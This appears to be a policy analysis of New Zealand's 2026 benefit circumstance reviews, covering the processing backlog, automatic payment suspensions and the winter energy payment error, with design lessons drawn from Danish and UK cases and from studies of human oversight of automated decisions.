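In March 2026 MSD began requiring people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. Under the design in MSD's *Appendix 1*, people receive at least 20 working days' notice. If they report no change, the payment continues, and for most of the benefits this happens automatically. If they report a change, staff have to process it. If they do not reply, the payment stops automatically on the review date.

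The plan depended on most people having nothing to report. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) acknowledges that the ministry expected a third of those who replied to report a change, but about 80 per cent did. For every 1,000 replies, staff therefore had about 800 changes to process instead of 333. Fewer people than expected used the online form, around 46 per cent according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. A fault also stopped some of the emails that told people they had a message from the ministry, which led to more calls.

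Some people's replies were still unprocessed on their review date, and their payments stopped. The ministry found that this had happened to 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, with some people in both groups. Arrears averaged NZ$390 in the first group and NZ$140 in the second. Some people had their payments restored before the next payday and lost nothing.

In answer to an information request, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) acknowledged that it had no system for tracking whether people had returned their forms. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament he was confident nobody had lost payments because of processing delays, but apologised a week later (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*). Staff had to go through 51,000 files individually to count the people affected.

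A separate mistake stopped winter energy payments to 16,270 people on a state or veteran's pension. The government had not intended the new reviews to affect these payments, but the ministry left the exception out of the legislation. Waatea News reports that a staff member queried a suspension on 30 April, two days after the payments began. For the next three months, the ministry told people who asked that the system was working as the law intended. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August.

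The rule behind the energy payments needed checking. More staff could have compared the suspensions with the legislation and still found them correct. The employee who asked the question in April had already noticed a problem, but nobody passed the question to someone who could get the rule changed.

### What more staff could have prevented

The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) blames both failures on the government's job cuts. The union says that the ministry has lost more than 700 roles, almost a tenth of its workforce, and that the errors would not have happened without the cuts.

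The claim is plausible for the backlog. The ministry cleared it by mid-August and says it has assigned more resources to the work. Crimp's *MSD workload behind partial scrap of govt work programme* reports from official documents that staff were already short of time before the reviews began. But the ministry blames a bad forecast, and even a fully staffed agency that planned for 333 changes could have struggled with 800. The union has not shown that the lost roles would have gone to processing these forms. The ministry's chief executive says its payment accuracy had been falling since around the pandemic or earlier, so the recent cuts cannot be the only reason for its errors.

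The Public Service Association's argument about automation is less clear. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the union warns that relying more on automated decisions would cause even bigger mistakes, but describes the law change as "processed by real people". Computers were already involved, since the New Zealand government (2025) had announced that automated decision-making would administer parts of the reviews, and the design had payments stop automatically.

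There is no published evidence that the program miscalculated anything. But it stopped payments on the review date whether or not staff had read the replies. If payments had continued until staff read each reply, the backlog would mainly have delayed changes to people's rates. The Danish system had a similar flaw, because it could cut a benefit while the caseworker's task was still open.

### Choosing which cases to investigate

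An agency that cannot investigate everybody can compare how many errors each kind of inquiry corrects in the time available. Suppose half of a group of suspensions are wrong, and that telephone calls correct 70 per cent of the wrongful suspensions they reach while home visits correct 90 per cent. A call takes 20 minutes and a visit takes three hours, including travel. In three hours, an official can make nine calls and correct about three wrongful suspensions on average, or make one visit and correct an average of 0.45. If only 5 per cent of the suspensions are wrong, nine calls will correct about 0.3 on average.

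The agency should therefore start by calling people in groups where the records are often wrong, with those who have no other income first. It should also contact a small random sample of everyone else, or it will never find errors in files that look normal. The sample also lets it test its selection criteria. DUO could have used one to find out whether vocational students really made more false claims.

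MSD chose to check everyone on the affected benefits, about 330,000 people, every year. This avoids singling anyone out. Eighty per cent of replies reported a change, which suggests that many of MSD's records were out of date, though a reported change does not always alter the payment. The ministry expects later rounds to take less time as its records improve. Starting with fewer people would have exposed the bad forecast before it affected thousands. No published trial appears to compare different ways of choosing benefit cases for a circumstances check.

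### Notice before payment stops

HMRC now writes to families before suspending child benefit, so eligible families who reply in time avoid a gap in their income. The New Zealand and Danish cases show that notice is not enough to prevent this gap if the payment stops whatever happens to the reply.

Danish job centres had to enter an end date for each exemption from the 225-hour rule. Some entered one without considering whether the exemption should end. As the date approached, the benefits system KY automatically sent the person a letter proposing to reduce the benefit. If the person did not reply, the municipality often reduced it. By May 2022, municipalities expected to repay about 19 million kroner in some 5,700 cases involving unmarried people who should have been exempt.

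These people were exempt because of their limited capacity for work, and some may also have struggled with official letters. The agency's own job centres had the best evidence about them, so an official could have consulted the job centre before treating silence as agreement. In June 2022 the Danish authorities removed the compulsory end date. Ombudsmanden cites auditors who found that leaving the date open, or setting it at least a year ahead, helped reduce the risk of wrongful cuts.

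Under a safer design, the agency would keep paying people whose replies it has not yet read. It would pay some people who turn out to be ineligible, and some might send an incomplete form just to gain time. The agency could limit both problems by reading replies promptly.

### A telephone or in-person route

More than half of the New Zealand reviews did not come through the online form, so an agency that offered only that route would exclude many people or make them find help. DWP's calls to disability claimants and oral hearings in Northern Ireland provide encouraging evidence that conversation corrects errors, but this evidence does not come from randomised trials.

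Speaking to the person can also help an agency meet data protection law. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court considered whether decisions were solely automated. The evidence of real human involvement included training advisers to make independent assessments and discussing the results with the people concerned. The ruling does not establish that such discussions make decisions more accurate.

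Officials may need to check a detail with someone else, such as a landlord, because callers can lie. They need the citizen's cooperation to know whom to ask, and some people may reasonably not want their landlord to know that they claim benefits.

### Reviewers without savings or fraud targets

DWP once expected its internal reviews to uphold 80 per cent of original decisions, but dropped the target after it became public in 2017. The target gave managers a reason to worry about too many reversals even if the original decisions were wrong. A reviewer judged on money saved or fraud detected faces similar pressure. Elin Marsh's case would count as a success for that reviewer as long as her child benefit stayed suspended.

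Removing such targets costs little, but no study seems to have isolated the effect. The share of disability reviews that changed an award rose after DWP dropped its target, but the department had also begun telephoning claimants. A separate review team may help too, though its members may rely on the same guidance and reach the same conclusions. Agencies still need fraud investigators, who should be able to give a reviewer evidence without controlling the result.

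### A first judgment before seeing the system's result

Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice harmed people's decisions less when they saw it after making their own judgement. But *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which judging first did not help 19 veterinary radiologists tell good advice from bad. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing an AI system's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

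This favours the practice when the official has evidence the system lacks, such as an account of where a family lives. But the practice would be awkward to arrange for many benefit reviews, because the official knows from the start that the program has stopped the payment.

### Published reversal figures

Agencies should publish how often reviews change decisions, broken down by region, type of decision and whether the reviewer obtained new evidence. A figure for Northern Ireland alone would have revealed HMRC's difficulty there much sooner than the national total. No study appears to have tested whether publishing these figures alone makes decisions more accurate.

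A low reversal figure can mislead because an agency can reach it either by making good decisions or by making its decisions hard to challenge. KL noted that very few people appealed under the 225-hour rule and took this as a sign that citizens found the rule hard to understand. An agency that treats few reversals as success may also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. Agencies should therefore publish the results of random checks alongside their reversal figures.

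Reviewers could use this information too. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their corrections made any difference. Redesigning the screen did not remove that uncertainty. The group was small and its work differed from benefit reviews, but an official who keeps correcting the same fault has a similar reason to want to know whether anyone has fixed it.
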